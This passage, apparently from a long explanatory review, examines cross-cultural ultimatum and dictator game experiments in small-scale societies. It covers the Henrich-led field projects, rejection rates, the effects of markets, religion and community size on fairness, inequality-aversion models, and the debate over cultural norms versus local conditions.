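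The Au and Gnau don't fit any of these descriptions, since responders there rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it.

The overall rejection rate can hide these differences. It was similar among the Orma (4%) and the Machiguenga (5%), but Orma responders received no offers of 20% or less, while Machiguenga responders received ten and accepted nine. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the Orma would have responded to an offer of 15%.

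Offers also vary a great deal within each society. The proposer's society accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Among the Hadza, the average offer was 40% in the largest camp and 27% in the smaller ones, a gap a couple of points larger than that between the Tsimane and the Machiguenga.

A comparison in the Ecuadorian village of Conambo separates proposers' habits from responders' unusually well. Achuar and Quichua people live together there and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same mix of responders and the same risk of rejection for any given offer. If both groups had judged that risk correctly and wanted only money, they should have made the same offers. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average, while Quichua proposers offered 25%. Each group had only 14 or 15 proposers, so the size of the gap is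 uncertain, but the gap is hard to explain by what responders would accept.

### Did proposers offer more than they needed to?

Henrich and colleagues estimated the income-maximising offer wherever responders rejected some offers and were more willing to accept larger ones. To check how much these estimates depended on chance, they randomly resampled each society's actual offers and simulated a response to each, using the observed rejection rate for offers of that size. They then recalculated the average offer and the income-maximising offer, repeated the process 1,000 times, and counted how often the average offer was lower. This should almost never happen if proposers reliably give more than a selfish person would.

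For the Machiguenga, this happened in 1.2% of the samples, so proposers there almost certainly offered more than they needed to, but the extra money was small. Responders rejected one in ten of the lowest offers. If that rate applies to an offer of 15%, the proposer can expect to earn 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77% of the stake. An offer of 26% that everyone accepts leaves the proposer with 74%, so the apparent generosity cost about 3% of the stake.

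For the Hadza, it happened in 25.5% of the samples, which is too often to rule out selfish proposers. Responders accepted 57% of the offers of 20% or less, so a proposer offering 20% could expect to earn about 46% of the stake (0.8 × 0.57). An offer of 30% earns more than that if at least two thirds of responders accept it, and Hadza responders accepted 30 of the 34 offers above 20%. The average Hadza offer of 33% is close to what a selfish proposer would choose if they knew how likely responders were to accept each offer.

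In most of the other societies where Henrich and colleagues could estimate the income-maximising offer, the average offer was clearly above it. They found that dislike of risk could explain this only if proposers were absurdly cautious. Even in the least extreme case, the Shona, who are farmers in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to value four cents for certain as much as an even chance of $9. With utility equal to money raised to the power r, as in the earlier example, that means an r of about 0.13. When the researchers offered real gambles to the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania, people in both groups liked risk, and those who liked it more didn't make lower offers.

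Proposers' ignorance of the odds of rejection is a better explanation. Each of the 1,000 samples gives a slightly different income-maximising offer, and a very pessimistic proposer might believe the highest one is correct. Among the Shona, Orma, Machiguenga and Mapuche, the average offer was no more than 4 percentage points above that highest value, so a selfish but pessimistic proposer who was new to the game could have made similar offers.

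The dictator game removes the fear of rejection. The researchers ran it in three of the societies, and average gifts were 31% of the stake among the Orma, 20% among the Hadza and 32% among the Tsimane. These are 70, 60 and 86% of the same groups' ultimatum offers. Few people in any of the three gave nothing, the most common choice among students. So fear of rejection probably doesn't explain most of what these proposers offered in the ultimatum game.

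### How few low offers there were

The rejection data from the first project are much weaker than the data on offers. Outside Lamalera, the project produced only 79 offers of 20% or less, and 56 of those came from the Hadza, Shona, Mapuche and Machiguenga. The other ten societies produced 23 in total. The 100% rejection rate for low offers among the Au is based on one person's response to one offer.

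Even the Hadza rejection rate of 43% is imprecise. It comes from nine rejections in 21 offers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 66%. The Machiguenga rate was 10%, but if the two peoples' true rates were equal, samples this small would differ at least this much about 11% of the time.

The evidence on the Tsimane is stronger than the five low offers in the table suggest. If the cutoff for a low offer is raised from 20% to 30%, they received about 33 low offers and accepted all of them, which would be unlikely if their true rejection rate were above roughly 11%. Raising the cutoff doesn't similarly strengthen the evidence on the Ache and Orma, because proposers in both societies made so few low offers under either cutoff.

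### The second project

The team returned to the field in the early 2000s with a design meant to fix this. It published the results in two articles, in 2006 and 2010, and a 2014 book, *Experimenting with Social Norms*. Ensminger and Henrich write that four of the original populations took part again and twelve sites were new.

*Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) reports ultimatum game data from 15 populations, with 428 proposers and 424 responders. The stake was about one day's wage everywhere. The researchers used the strategy method, so each responder decided in advance whether to accept each of eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole stake in steps of 10%. They picked participants at random from the adults in each community, read from translated scripts and tested every player's understanding.

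The table lists the populations by average minimum acceptable offer. It also gives the average maximum acceptable offer, which is below 100% if some responders refuse very generous offers.

| Population | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | Mean highest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusii (Kenya) | 40% | 38% | 100% |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 51% | 37% | 83% |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | 25% | 30% | 100% |
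| Rural Missouri (United States) | 48% | 28% | not asked |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26% | 25% | 100% |
| Emory University students (United States) | 41% | 21% | 100% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 44% | 20% | 93% |
| Dolgan and Nganasan (Siberia) | 43% | 15% | 98% |
| Accra (Ghana) | 44% | 13% | 88% |
| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 48% | 12% | 88% |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 37% | 7% | 98% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 27% | 7% | 100% |
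| Isanga (Tanzania) | 38% | 7% | 98% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 40% | 6% | 95% |
| Samburu (Kenya) | 35% | 6% | 97% |

Students, Missourians and residents of Accra serve as comparisons with the small-scale societies. They fall within the range of those societies on both offers and minimum acceptable offers.

In every population, responders became more willing to accept as offers rose from zero to half. Refusals fell most steeply among the Gusii and Maragoli, where almost everyone refused the lowest offers and almost everyone accepted half. They fell more gradually among the Hadza. In Fiji and among the Samburu, few people refused even the lowest offers, so refusals could not fall much. Above half, refusals stayed rare in most places but became more common again in some, most clearly among the Sursurunga. Some Sursurunga and Hadza responders refused exactly half, but no one in the other populations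 did.

Average offers ranged from 25% to 51%. Most populations had about 30 proposers, and individual offers within a population typically had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so each average has a margin of error of roughly 5 points. If all 15 true averages were equal, chance would usually spread the measured averages over about 9 points. The observed spread of 26 points is almost three times that. But some differences between populations, such as the one between the Shuar and the Yasawans, are too small to interpret.

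Three small-scale societies appear in both tables. The average offer hardly changed among the Au, from 43 to 44%, but it fell from 33 to 26% among the Hadza and from 37 to 27% among the Tsimane. The Au still offered much more than the other two. But changes of 7 and 10 percentage points within one society are as large as many differences between societies, so these experiments can't support a precise single figure for the Hadza or the Tsimane.

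The Maragoli made puzzlingly low offers. Their average offer was 5 points below their responders' average minimum, which means many proposers must have offered less than a typical responder would accept. They also offered 10 points less than they had given in the dictator game, although the threat of rejection should have pushed their offers up. By contrast, the Gusii, who are also Kenyan farmers and had equally strict responders, offered slightly more than their responders' average minimum.

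### What an average minimum of 7% means

The averages at the bottom of the table are easy to misread. Even a responder who wants only money may refuse an offer of nothing, since refusing it loses them nothing. Because offers went up in steps of 10%, that person's minimum acceptable offer would be recorded as 10%. An average of 6 or 7% could therefore come from a population in which nobody would pay to punish a low offer, or from one in which most people accept everything and a few are very demanding.

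The Tsimane are close to the first case. *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish*, by Gurven, reports that 21 of 33 responders would refuse an offer of nothing, one would refuse 10%, and nobody would refuse 20% or more.

The Shuar have the same average but are closer to the second case. Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, found that only six of 20 responders would refuse an offer of nothing, but two of the six set their minimums at 40 and 50%. Those two account for well over half of the Shuar average. With two other people in their place, the average might have been nearer 3%, and the Shuar would have looked like the most tolerant responders in the project.

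### The Shuar of Chinimpi

Barrett and Haley ran the games in 2002 in Chinimpi, a Shuar village of about 300 people in eastern Ecuador. The Shuar were an interesting case because they share many customs with the Achuar, who had offered 43% in the first project, but sometimes live in the same villages as the Quichua, who had offered 25%. The average Shuar offer was 37%, between the two, and the most common offer was half.

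The threat of rejection seems to have made little difference to these offers. The same people gave an average of 35% in the dictator game, which didn't differ significantly from their average ultimatum offer. However, people who gave a lot in one game did not reliably give a lot in the other, so the similar averages don't show that each person followed a stable rule.

Shuar responders were reluctant to refuse offers, but in a third game about half of Shuar onlookers said they would pay to punish a proposer who gave 20% or less. An onlooker in that game could pay 10% of the stake to take 30% of it away from a proposer who had divided the money with somebody else. In the ultimatum game, responders could have punished the proposer more severely, without losing any money, by refusing an offer of nothing, yet 70% said they would accept it.

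Low rejection rates therefore don't necessarily mean that people find low offers acceptable. One possible reason for the difference is that a rejection wipes out the whole stake, while the fine leaves most of the money with someone. But the study can't test this, and Barrett and Haley urge caution about the data because so few people played each role.

### The Tsimane, twice

The Tsimane live in small villages in lowland Bolivia, where they farm, fish and hunt. In 1999, Gurven ran the ultimatum game in five villages and found an average offer of 37%, with no rejections. In 2002, he ran the new version in one village, Cosincho. Offers there were significantly lower than in the five earlier villages combined, and significantly lower than in three of the five individually. Cosincho's offers were more like those of the Machiguenga than like those of several other Tsimane villages.

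It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the village and how much from the procedure. The 1999 game allowed offers in steps of 5%, and responders answered real offers. But the villages already differed in 1999, when they all used the same procedure, and a person's village was the best predictor of their offer.

Based on the 2002 rejection data, a selfish proposer should have offered 10%. Thirty-two of 33 responders would accept that offer, so its expected return was 0.9 × 0.97, or 87% of the stake, and no other offer earned more. Only 11% of proposers offered 10%, while two thirds offered 20 or 30%. A proposer who offered the average of 27% gave up about 14% of the stake by not offering 10%, compared with 3% among the Machiguenga.

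Fear of rejection is unlikely to explain these offers, even if some proposers misjudged the responders. The same people had given almost as much in the dictator game, with an average difference of only 1.9 percentage points. But they played the dictator game first, so some may have repeated their earlier choice.

Gurven argues that Tsimane responders accept low offers because they don't see them as breaking a rule. When he asked how people should share various goods, a common answer was "you can give what you want". The Tsimane expect equal halves only when hunters divide game, and the money in the experiment was a gift from outside that neither player had earned. The Tsimane do punish people for things they regard as wrong. One man stopped hunting and sharing with a partner who had repeatedly left him out when dividing meat, and relatives beat a man who had been unfaithful to his wife.

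This account is reasonable and fits the idea that people reject offers that violate a local fairness norm. But the Tsimane also tend to avoid confrontation, and acceptance alone doesn't show whether people saw nothing wrong with an offer or preferred not to make trouble. The onlooker game helps a little, because onlookers had no offer of their own to protect. In another Tsimane village, six of 23 onlookers would pay to punish a gift of nothing, but only two would punish a gift of 10%. That is far fewer than among the Shuar and fits Gurven's view that most Tsimane don't see small gifts as an offence.

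### No society fitted pure self-interest

Neither project found a society in which most proposers offered the smallest possible amount, and the lowest average offer in both was 25%. Henrich and colleagues conclude that the selfish model fails in every society they studied, but it fails more clearly for proposers than for responders. In about half of the societies in the first project, responders behaved much as the model predicts, either because they accepted low offers or because they hardly received any. Refusing 20% offers is common among students but not universal.

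*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), which reports on the second project, makes the stronger claim that people in all 15 populations showed some willingness to pay to punish others as the division became more unequal, though the degree varied widely. This is beyond doubt for the Gusii and Maragoli, but for the Tsimane it rests on the one responder in Cosincho who would refuse an offer of 10% and the handful of onlookers who would pay to impose a fine.

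The evidence against the view that proposers are selfish is stronger, because it doesn't depend on their beliefs about responders. In the second project's dictator games, average gifts ranged from 26% among the Hadza and the Tsimane to 47% in Sanquianga and rural Missouri.

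## Do markets, religion and community size explain the variation?

The differences between small-scale societies are too large to be due to chance. The researchers who measured them suspected that the differences come from how people make a living. Someone who regularly works or trades with people outside the family needs habits for sharing with them, and might bring those habits to the game.

### Ranking the societies

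To test this on the first project's data, Henrich and colleagues scored each society on two main features. The first, payoffs to cooperation, is how much economic life depends on working with people outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane, whose families are almost self-sufficient, scored 1, the lowest. Lamalera, where whaling takes large crews, scored 7, the highest. The second, market integration, is how often people buy, sell and work for wages. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared, and the Orma ranked higher because they often trade livestock and take paid work.

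The fieldworkers ranked the societies on each feature themselves, as nobody had measured either one directly. They discussed what the feature meant, then stood in a line and compared the society they had studied with those of the people on either side, swapping places until nobody needed to move.

They also ranked the societies on anonymity, privacy, political complexity and settlement size. Market integration had a correlation of 0.93 with anonymity, 0.91 with political complexity and 0.73 with settlement size, so the data couldn't separate the effects of these features. Henrich and colleagues averaged the ranks for market integration, complexity and settlement size into one index, which runs from 1.25 for the Hadza to 10 for the Shona. Their regression gives

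mean offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market index

Moving from the lowest to the highest cooperation score adds about 13 percentage points to the mean offer, and the same move on the market index adds about 10. The standard errors are large, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.6 to 3.6 points per step for cooperation and 0.1 to 2.3 for the market index. Together, the two explain 47% of the variance in mean offers after adjusting for the number of predictors, or about 54% before adjusting.

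Henrich, Boyd and colleagues first reported this analysis in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, where they put the share of variance explained at 68%, with standardised coefficients of about 0.3 for both predictors. Those numbers are inconsistent, because two standardised coefficients of 0.3 can explain at most 36% of the variance. The later, lower figure seems more reliable.

### What 15 societies can show

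The regression has 17 data points because Henrich and colleagues entered Sangu herders and farmers separately, as they did resettled and unresettled Shona. Several other points aren't independent either. The Achuar and Quichua in the sample live in the same village, and one researcher ran the game among both the Au and the Gnau. If neighbouring peoples share customs for reasons unrelated to markets, the regression has fewer than 17 independent data points.

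The rankings could also be biased. The fieldworkers ranked the societies before the joint analysis, but they had run the games themselves and presumably remembered whether people had been generous. Only the complexity ranking was checked independently. Allen Johnson, an outside anthropologist who didn't know the results, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.9 with Henrich's.

Small mistakes in the rankings probably don't matter much. Henrich and colleagues swapped each pair of neighbouring ranks in turn, and the estimated effects stayed much the same. Giving larger samples more weight also produced similar results. But neither check rules out a bias affecting a whole ranking, or a cause that nobody ranked.

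They also tested whether proposers in more market-oriented societies simply faced tougher responders. Adding the income-maximising offer to the regression barely changed the other two effects, and the income-maximising offer itself had no significant effect. But they could include only nine groups, so this is weak evidence against a strategic explanation.

### Individual traits predicted little

The first project found little evidence that people who trade more make higher offers than their neighbours, as they should if buying and selling teaches people to offer more. Wage labour was associated with higher offers only among the Orma and was unrelated to offers in six other societies. Machiguenga who used more land for cash crops tended to offer more, but this result was only marginally significant, and the Au and Gnau showed no such relationship. Distance to market didn't predict offers in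 any of the three societies where the researchers tested it.

Across all the societies, sex, age, education and relative wealth didn't predict offers once Henrich and colleagues controlled for the proposer's society. Age, sex and relative wealth didn't predict rejections either. They found a few exceptions within single societies. Among the Tsimane, men offered somewhat more than women, and less educated people offered somewhat more than educated ones, though both results were marginal.

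Wealth was significant in only one of 12 datasets, and chance alone would produce 0.6 such results on average. That one result may still be real. It comes from a public goods game, in which Orma men could contribute money to a common pot. The players recognised the game as a *harambee*, a village collection for things like schools and roads, to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer men gave more in that game but didn't offer more in the ultimatum game.

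The lack of a link between individuals' trading and their offers could mean that offers follow a norm shared by the whole community, so a Machiguenga man who works for wages would play like his neighbours who don't. Alternatively, the cause may be some other difference between market-oriented societies and the rest, rather than markets themselves. The samples were also small, so the studies could easily have missed a modest effect within a society.

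### Why markets and large communities might need new norms

The second project started from a more explicit theory. Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. For most of human history, people dealt mainly with relatives and with others they would meet again. Kinship, returned favours and reputation kept most dealings fair.
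2. These protections are weak in trade between strangers. Such trade works better when both sides expect fair treatment, so groups with a norm of treating strangers fairly can trade more and at lower cost.
3. World religions may strengthen such norms through shared rituals and the belief that a god rewards and punishes.
4. As a community grows, people lose track of who has behaved badly, so reputation becomes a weaker deterrent. Fairness then depends on many people being willing to punish offenders at their own expense.
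5. Groups with effective norms prosper and spread, through conquest or because others copy them. Their members come to hold the norms as personal values and follow them even in a one-shot game with an anonymous partner.

Offers should therefore be higher where people depend more on markets and belong to a world religion, and responders should be more willing to reject low offers in larger communities. The rival view is that people evolved to deal with kin and friends, and mistakenly apply the same instincts to strangers. That view gives no obvious reason for offers to rise with market integration.

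### Better measures, and what they predicted

Ensminger and Henrich acknowledge that the first project had only a subjective ranking of market integration and no systematic data on income, wealth and education. For the second project, the team measured market integration as the average share of calories that a community's households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This ran from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri. The team also asked people about their religion, counting Christianity and Islam as world religions, and recorded the size of each community, which ranged from 20 to 4,600 people.

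The table shows the estimated effects on offers, in percentage points of the stake, after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The last column is for the game in which an onlooker can pay to fine the proposer.

| Difference between proposers | Ultimatum offer | Dictator offer | Offer with an onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community buys 20 points more of its calories | +2.0 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
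| Proposer belongs to a world religion | +10.4 | +6.4 | +0.5 |

The market effect is statistically significant in all three games, while the religion effect is clear only in the ultimatum game. The predicted ultimatum offer is about 20 points higher in a community that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that buys no food and has a local religion. That is most of the range between the population averages, but all nine predictors together explain only 14% of the variance in individual ultimatum offers.

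As in the first project, personal traits mattered little. Older people made somewhat higher ultimatum offers, but sex, education, income and wealth had no significant effect.

### How solid is the market effect?

The best evidence for the market effect comes from the dictator game, where the share of calories bought explains 52% of the variation in population averages. The relationship is weaker for ultimatum offers. Across the 14 populations with figures for both, the correlation between the average ultimatum offer and the share of calories bought is 0.43, which corresponds to 19% of the variation. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Henrich's regression gives a firmer result because it uses individual offers from 26 communities and includes the control variables. The estimated slope is almost the same in both analyses. Offers rise by about one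 percentage point of the stake for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of calories bought.

New Guinea is the main exception. The Au buy 1% of their calories and the Sursurunga 24%, yet they offered 44% and 51% on average. The Au had already made unexpectedly high offers in the first project, and the team added the Sursurunga partly to find out whether that was a fluke, which it was not. Without these two populations, the correlation for ultimatum offers rises to 0.72, but it would be wrong to leave them out, since the Sursurunga were included to test the hypothesis. People in New Guinea evidently have reasons unrelated to markets for making high offers.

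The dictator results suggest that fear of rejection doesn't produce the market effect. Henrich also added each population's average minimum acceptable offer to the analysis of ultimatum offers, and the effects of markets and religion didn't change. This supports the claim that people have internalized the norm.

People might still be generous because the experimenter is watching. To test this, the team ran some dictator games in which the researcher couldn't know what anyone gave. Ensminger and Henrich report that secrecy didn't change how much the Orma and Samburu gave, but made significantly more difference in rural Missouri. Missouri is also one of the two places where people buy all their food, so concern about the researcher's opinion may slightly exaggerate the market effect.

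It is also unclear what the games measure. Henrich argues that cash and anonymity bring to mind the rules people use in markets. If so, the results show that people who rarely use markets don't apply market rules to a windfall of cash, not that they care less about fairness in general. The Hadza, for example, made some of the lowest offers but share meat widely.

### Religion

The religion effect is much less certain. About 89% of participants belonged to a world religion, so the estimate depends on the small group who did not, and they were concentrated in a few places. Roughly half of the ultimatum proposers without a world religion were Hadza, none of whom reported one. The Hadza make low offers, but they also differ from the other populations in many ways besides religion.

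When Henrich controlled for the continent where people lived, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, while the effects of markets and community size remained. He calls any conclusion about religion tentative, which seems right. A convincing test would need many people with and without a world religion in otherwise similar communities.

### Do larger communities punish more?

Community size was the strongest predictor of minimum acceptable offers. With the other variables at their averages, the most common minimum predicted by the model rises from 0% in a community of 50 people to 50% in one of 5,000. Onlookers in larger communities were also more willing to pay to fine a player. This tests the theory more directly, because onlookers have no personal grievance.

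The other effects on punishment were less consistent. Market integration was associated with lower minimum acceptable offers, but only when the model also included community size. As onlookers, members of world religions fined proposers more readily than other people did, but as responders they did not set higher minimum acceptable offers.

The size effect depends heavily on two neighbouring peoples, the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. They live in by far the largest communities in the sample, with about 4,000 people each, and their average minimum acceptable offers are 38% and 30%. Across all 13 populations with usable figures, the correlation between average community size and the average minimum is 0.40, which could easily arise by chance. Without the Gusii and Maragoli, no positive relationship remains. The Samburu and the people of Isanga live in communities of 2,000 and 1,500 but have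 average minimums of only 6% and 7%, while the Sursurunga, with communities of under 200, average 37%.

These simple correlations don't account for income, markets or differences between communities within a population, but Henrich's model does. He also reports that the result still holds after allowing for people in the same population behaving alike. But statistical controls can't correct much for the two strictest large-community populations being neighbours tested by the same researcher. Evidence from large communities elsewhere would help more than further analysis of these data.

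### Which came first?

Even a strong correlation between trade and fairness would not show which causes the other. People may become fairer to strangers because they trade with them, or they may find it easier to trade because they already treat strangers fairly. A third factor, such as missionaries, schools or a stable government, could also encourage both trade and equal sharing.

The norms may also have come first. A community whose members already dealt fairly with strangers could have attracted traders and grown. Henrich's theory allows for this, because in it norms and markets develop together and successful groups spread both. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, since a correlation between markets and offers would fit either order of events.

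The direction of causation is also unclear for community size. Large communities may need more punishment, but willingness to punish may also allow communities to grow large. Henrich cites ethnographic evidence that communities without effective ways to punish offenders tend to split once they reach about 300 people. If that is right, the villages that remain large are the ones where people were already willing to punish.

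To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure offers before and after a change in market access that had nothing to do with local norms, such as a road built for another purpose. Neither project had such data, and Henrich and colleagues wrote that they had no way of knowing the direction of causality in the first one. The two projects establish at most that offers tend to be higher where people depend more on markets.

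### Could one trait explain all the games?

Offers seem to be higher in societies with more market activity, and responders seem to be stricter in larger communities, which suggests that generosity and willingness to punish vary separately. Barr and colleagues used the second project's data to test a simpler idea, that societies might differ only in how much people dislike inequality. If so, a single measure of that dislike for each society should predict what people do in every role.

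Their model resembles Fehr and Schmidt's but squares the gap between the players. With a stake of 1, a player's utility in a two-person game is

U = own money − (α/4) × (difference between the two shares)²

The parameter α measures dislike of inequality. A dictator who gives x keeps 1 − x, and the gap is 1 − 2x. The best gift is the one at which giving slightly more would reduce the discomfort from inequality by exactly as much as it costs, which is

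x = 1/2 − 1/(2α)

when α is at least 1, and zero otherwise. An ultimatum responder accepts x if it is at least (α/4)(1 − 2x)². The table shows what this implies.

| α | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest acceptable offer | Highest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 19% | 100% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% | 32% | 78% |

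Squaring the gap has two advantages over the Fehr–Schmidt formula. It allows for dictators who give amounts between nothing and half, as many do, and for people who dislike inequality so strongly that they reject offers well above half.

The model predicts proposers' behavior well. It implies that ultimatum and dictator offers should be equal except where dictators give very little, and across the 15 societies the two averages rise together almost one for one. Individuals also fit the pattern. Those who gave at least 20% as dictators offered about the same in the ultimatum game, while those who gave 0 or 10% raised their offers by 23 percentage points. As among the Tsimane, though, nearly everyone played both games in a row and may have repeated an earlier choice. But as the model predicts, average offers in the onlooker game, which had different proposers in most places, also rose with dictator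 gifts, as did the readiness to reject very high offers.

The model largely fails to predict how responders behave. It implies that minimum acceptable offers should be higher in societies where dictators give more, but Barr and colleagues found no visible relationship. Among the Gusii, the average dictator gift of 33% implies a minimum of about 22%, but the actual average was 38%. For the Samburu, the model implies about 27%, but the actual figure was 6%.

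Barr and colleagues report that they could reject the prediction for only three societies: the Gusii, the Tsimane and the people of Isanga. This count understates how poorly the prediction fits, because responders' answers varied relatively little in those three societies and the test seems to have been lenient where they varied more. The Samburu average, for example, is about 21 points below the prediction with a standard error of only about 2, yet the Samburu are not among the three.

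The model also implies that no offer should be rejected or fined, because it assumes that everyone in a society has the same α and knows it. When Barr and colleagues matched every proposer with every responder in the same society, 14% of the pairings ended in rejection. The rate was 51% among the Maragoli, 41% among the Sursurunga and 35% among the Hadza. In the onlooker game, 30% of the pairings led to a fine. A model in which people differ within a society and are unsure about one another could account for some of these rejections and fines, but it wouldn't explain why generous societies aren't stricter.

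Barr and colleagues suggest that societies also differ in their attitude to revenge, with the Gusii in favour of it and most others against. That would fit the data, but they had separate evidence only for Yasawa in Fiji, where people disapprove of revenge. Elsewhere, they infer the attitude from the same rejections and fines that it is supposed to explain. Their conclusion that inequality aversion is the main motive in these games is reasonable for proposers but too strong for responders.

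### Fairness from the shape of a network

Field data can't show what would happen if the same people lived in a differently organised society, but a simulation can try this with artificial people. In *Fair Topologies*, Mosleh and Heydari (2017) built 26 networks, most with 100 members, in which each member played the ultimatum game with everyone they were linked to.

Each member starts with a random offer and a random minimum acceptable offer. After every round, each member compares earnings with one randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour has earned more, the member copies the neighbour's offer and minimum about half the time, with small errors. The process continues until almost no members change. Mosleh and Heydari repeated it from 1,024 random starting points for each network and averaged the results.

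Offers ended up lowest where everyone was linked to everyone else or links were random. They were higher in networks of tight clusters, because a few fair members who mostly play with one another can do well and be copied before less generous strategies replace theirs. Offers were also higher where a few hubs had many links and most members had few, but this effect disappeared when starting offers and minimum acceptable offers were no higher than half, a plausible limit for most societies.

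Mosleh and Heydari connect these results to the first field project. They suggest that clusters correspond to high payoffs to cooperation, since people in a cluster mostly deal with one another. They also suggest that hubs correspond to market integration, since many people deal with the same traders. But nobody measured the networks in the 15 societies, and other matches are just as plausible. Machiguenga families keep largely to themselves, which looks like strong clustering, yet they made very low offers. Markets give people many more partners, and in the simulation, offers fall as links per person increase.

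The simulation shows that fair offers can spread through imitation alone, without anyone caring about fairness, and that who meets whom can affect how far they spread. In the model, the network must cause any difference in spread, because nothing else changes. The simulation can't show whether networks have this effect in actual societies. Mosleh and Heydari say that finding out requires experiments in which otherwise similar groups differ only in who interacts with whom.

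## Are the differences cultural, or do they come from local conditions and test methods?

Comparing a Machiguenga village with a Tsimane village means comparing two places as well as two cultures. The villages may differ in size, food supply, how closely neighbours are related and who ran the experiment. Oosterbeek and colleagues raised this objection about cities, and it matters more for small societies, where one or two villages often represent a whole people. Researchers can respond by visiting many villages of the same people, or by comparing two peoples who live in the same place.

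### Twenty-one villages of one people

Lamba and Mace (2013), in *The evolution of fairness*, took the first approach with the Pahari Korwa, a fairly isolated people in central India who still depend on hunting and gathering. The Pahari Korwa share a language, but forests and hills separate their villages. If they also shared a fairness norm, proposers should make similar offers in every village, and those offers should fit what responders are willing to accept.

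In *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, the journalist Nicholas Hune-Brown describes a study in which researchers invited 340 people in 21 villages to play the ultimatum game once each, as either proposer or responder. The stake was 100 rupees, or about two days' pay. Half was the most common offer overall, but offers were around 30% in some villages and as high as 70% in others. Responders behaved alike everywhere. They rejected only five offers, though individual offers ranged from 5% to 80%.

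The spread between villages is probably too wide to be chance, even though each village supplied only about eight pairs. If every village had the same true average, and individual offers had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, as in the second field project, the 21 measured averages would typically span a little less than 20 points. They actually span about twice that, from 30 to 70%. Differences between researchers can't easily explain the spread, because the same team ran the same game in every village.

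Lamba and Mace conclude that the variation now credited to culturally transmitted norms may come from "individuals' sensitivity to local environmental conditions". Their results are strong evidence against a single norm for what every Pahari Korwa proposer should offer, but much weaker evidence against norms in general. With five refusals in total, at least 16 of the 21 villages had none, so there was almost no variation in responses for the offers to match. Accepting nearly any offer could also be a shared rule. Tsimane who told Gurven that people can give what they want seem to have had such a rule, and proposers could make very different offers without breaking it.

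Researchers also can't tell why two villages differ from the gap in their offers alone. People in one village might offer more because of their food supply, or because they have come to expect more from one another. Hune-Brown also raises the possibility that people choose to live near others who share their sense of what is fair.

In 2011, Lamba and Mace published a search for specific local causes among the Pahari Korwa, using a public goods game with money and another game with salt instead of the ultimatum game. Contributions of money varied with people's age and how many guests they invited to a festival. Behavior in the salt game varied with how many adult sisters a person had and how large the community was. Neither pair of variables predicted behavior in the other game. Lamba and Mace tested dozens of variables, so these associations may be due to chance.

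### The defence of cultural norms

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Lamba and Mace's 2011 paper in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012), before the ultimatum results appeared. Lamba and Mace had argued that the large field projects mostly sampled one community from each people. Henrich and colleagues answered that eight of the 15 sites in the first project and 11 of the 16 in the second included at least two communities.

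They also estimated how much of the variance in the second project's results is between sites and how much is between communities within a site. The rest, which the table leaves out, is variation among people in the same community.

| Measure | Between sites | Between communities within a site |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game | 29.5% | 1.8% |
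| Dictator offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |

For ultimatum offers, the figure in the second column is about an eighth of the figure in the first. The two should be about equal if the gaps between peoples were just gaps between randomly chosen villages. This is the best argument in the reply, but the small numbers are less precise than they look, because no site in the second project had more than four communities and several had only one.

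Another figure in the reply gives its case less support. In the first project, differences between Tsimane villages accounted for 13% of the variance in Tsimane ultimatum offers, while differences between all the societies accounted for 12% of the overall variance. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't mean that Tsimane villages differed as much as whole societies did. But they show that a single village can be unrepresentative of its society. Henrich and colleagues accept this for the smallest societies and contrast them with students in Europe and the United States, who play much alike even when they live thousands of miles apart.

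The two sides also disagree about what a cultural explanation claims. Lamba and Mace treat a link between behaviour and local conditions as evidence against culture. Henrich and colleagues say that norms can themselves adapt to local conditions, and that people weigh norms against self-interest, kinship and other motives. If a game doesn't bring a strong norm to mind, those motives should matter more, and behaviour may diverge between communities. This account is reasonable but hard to refute, since uniform offers would indicate a strong norm and scattered offers a weak one. To test it, researchers need to find out what people think is proper without inferring it from how they play.

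If people simply respond to their own circumstances, then age, wealth, kin and distance to market should explain most of the gap between villages. If each village has its own norm, people in the same village should still resemble one another after researchers allow for those factors. A later study of nine Tsimane communities, which used the dictator game, favours village norms. The village a person lived in remained an important predictor of how much they gave after the researchers had allowed for community size, distance to market and other features. An unmeasured local condition could still be responsible. Lamba and Mace are also partly right on this point, because norms that differ between Tsimane villages are not norms of the Tsimane as a people.

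### Two peoples in one place

The variance figures can't separate the effects of culture from those of environment, because sites differ in both. Comparing neighbouring peoples is a better test, because they share a climate, a regional economy and often the same experimenter.

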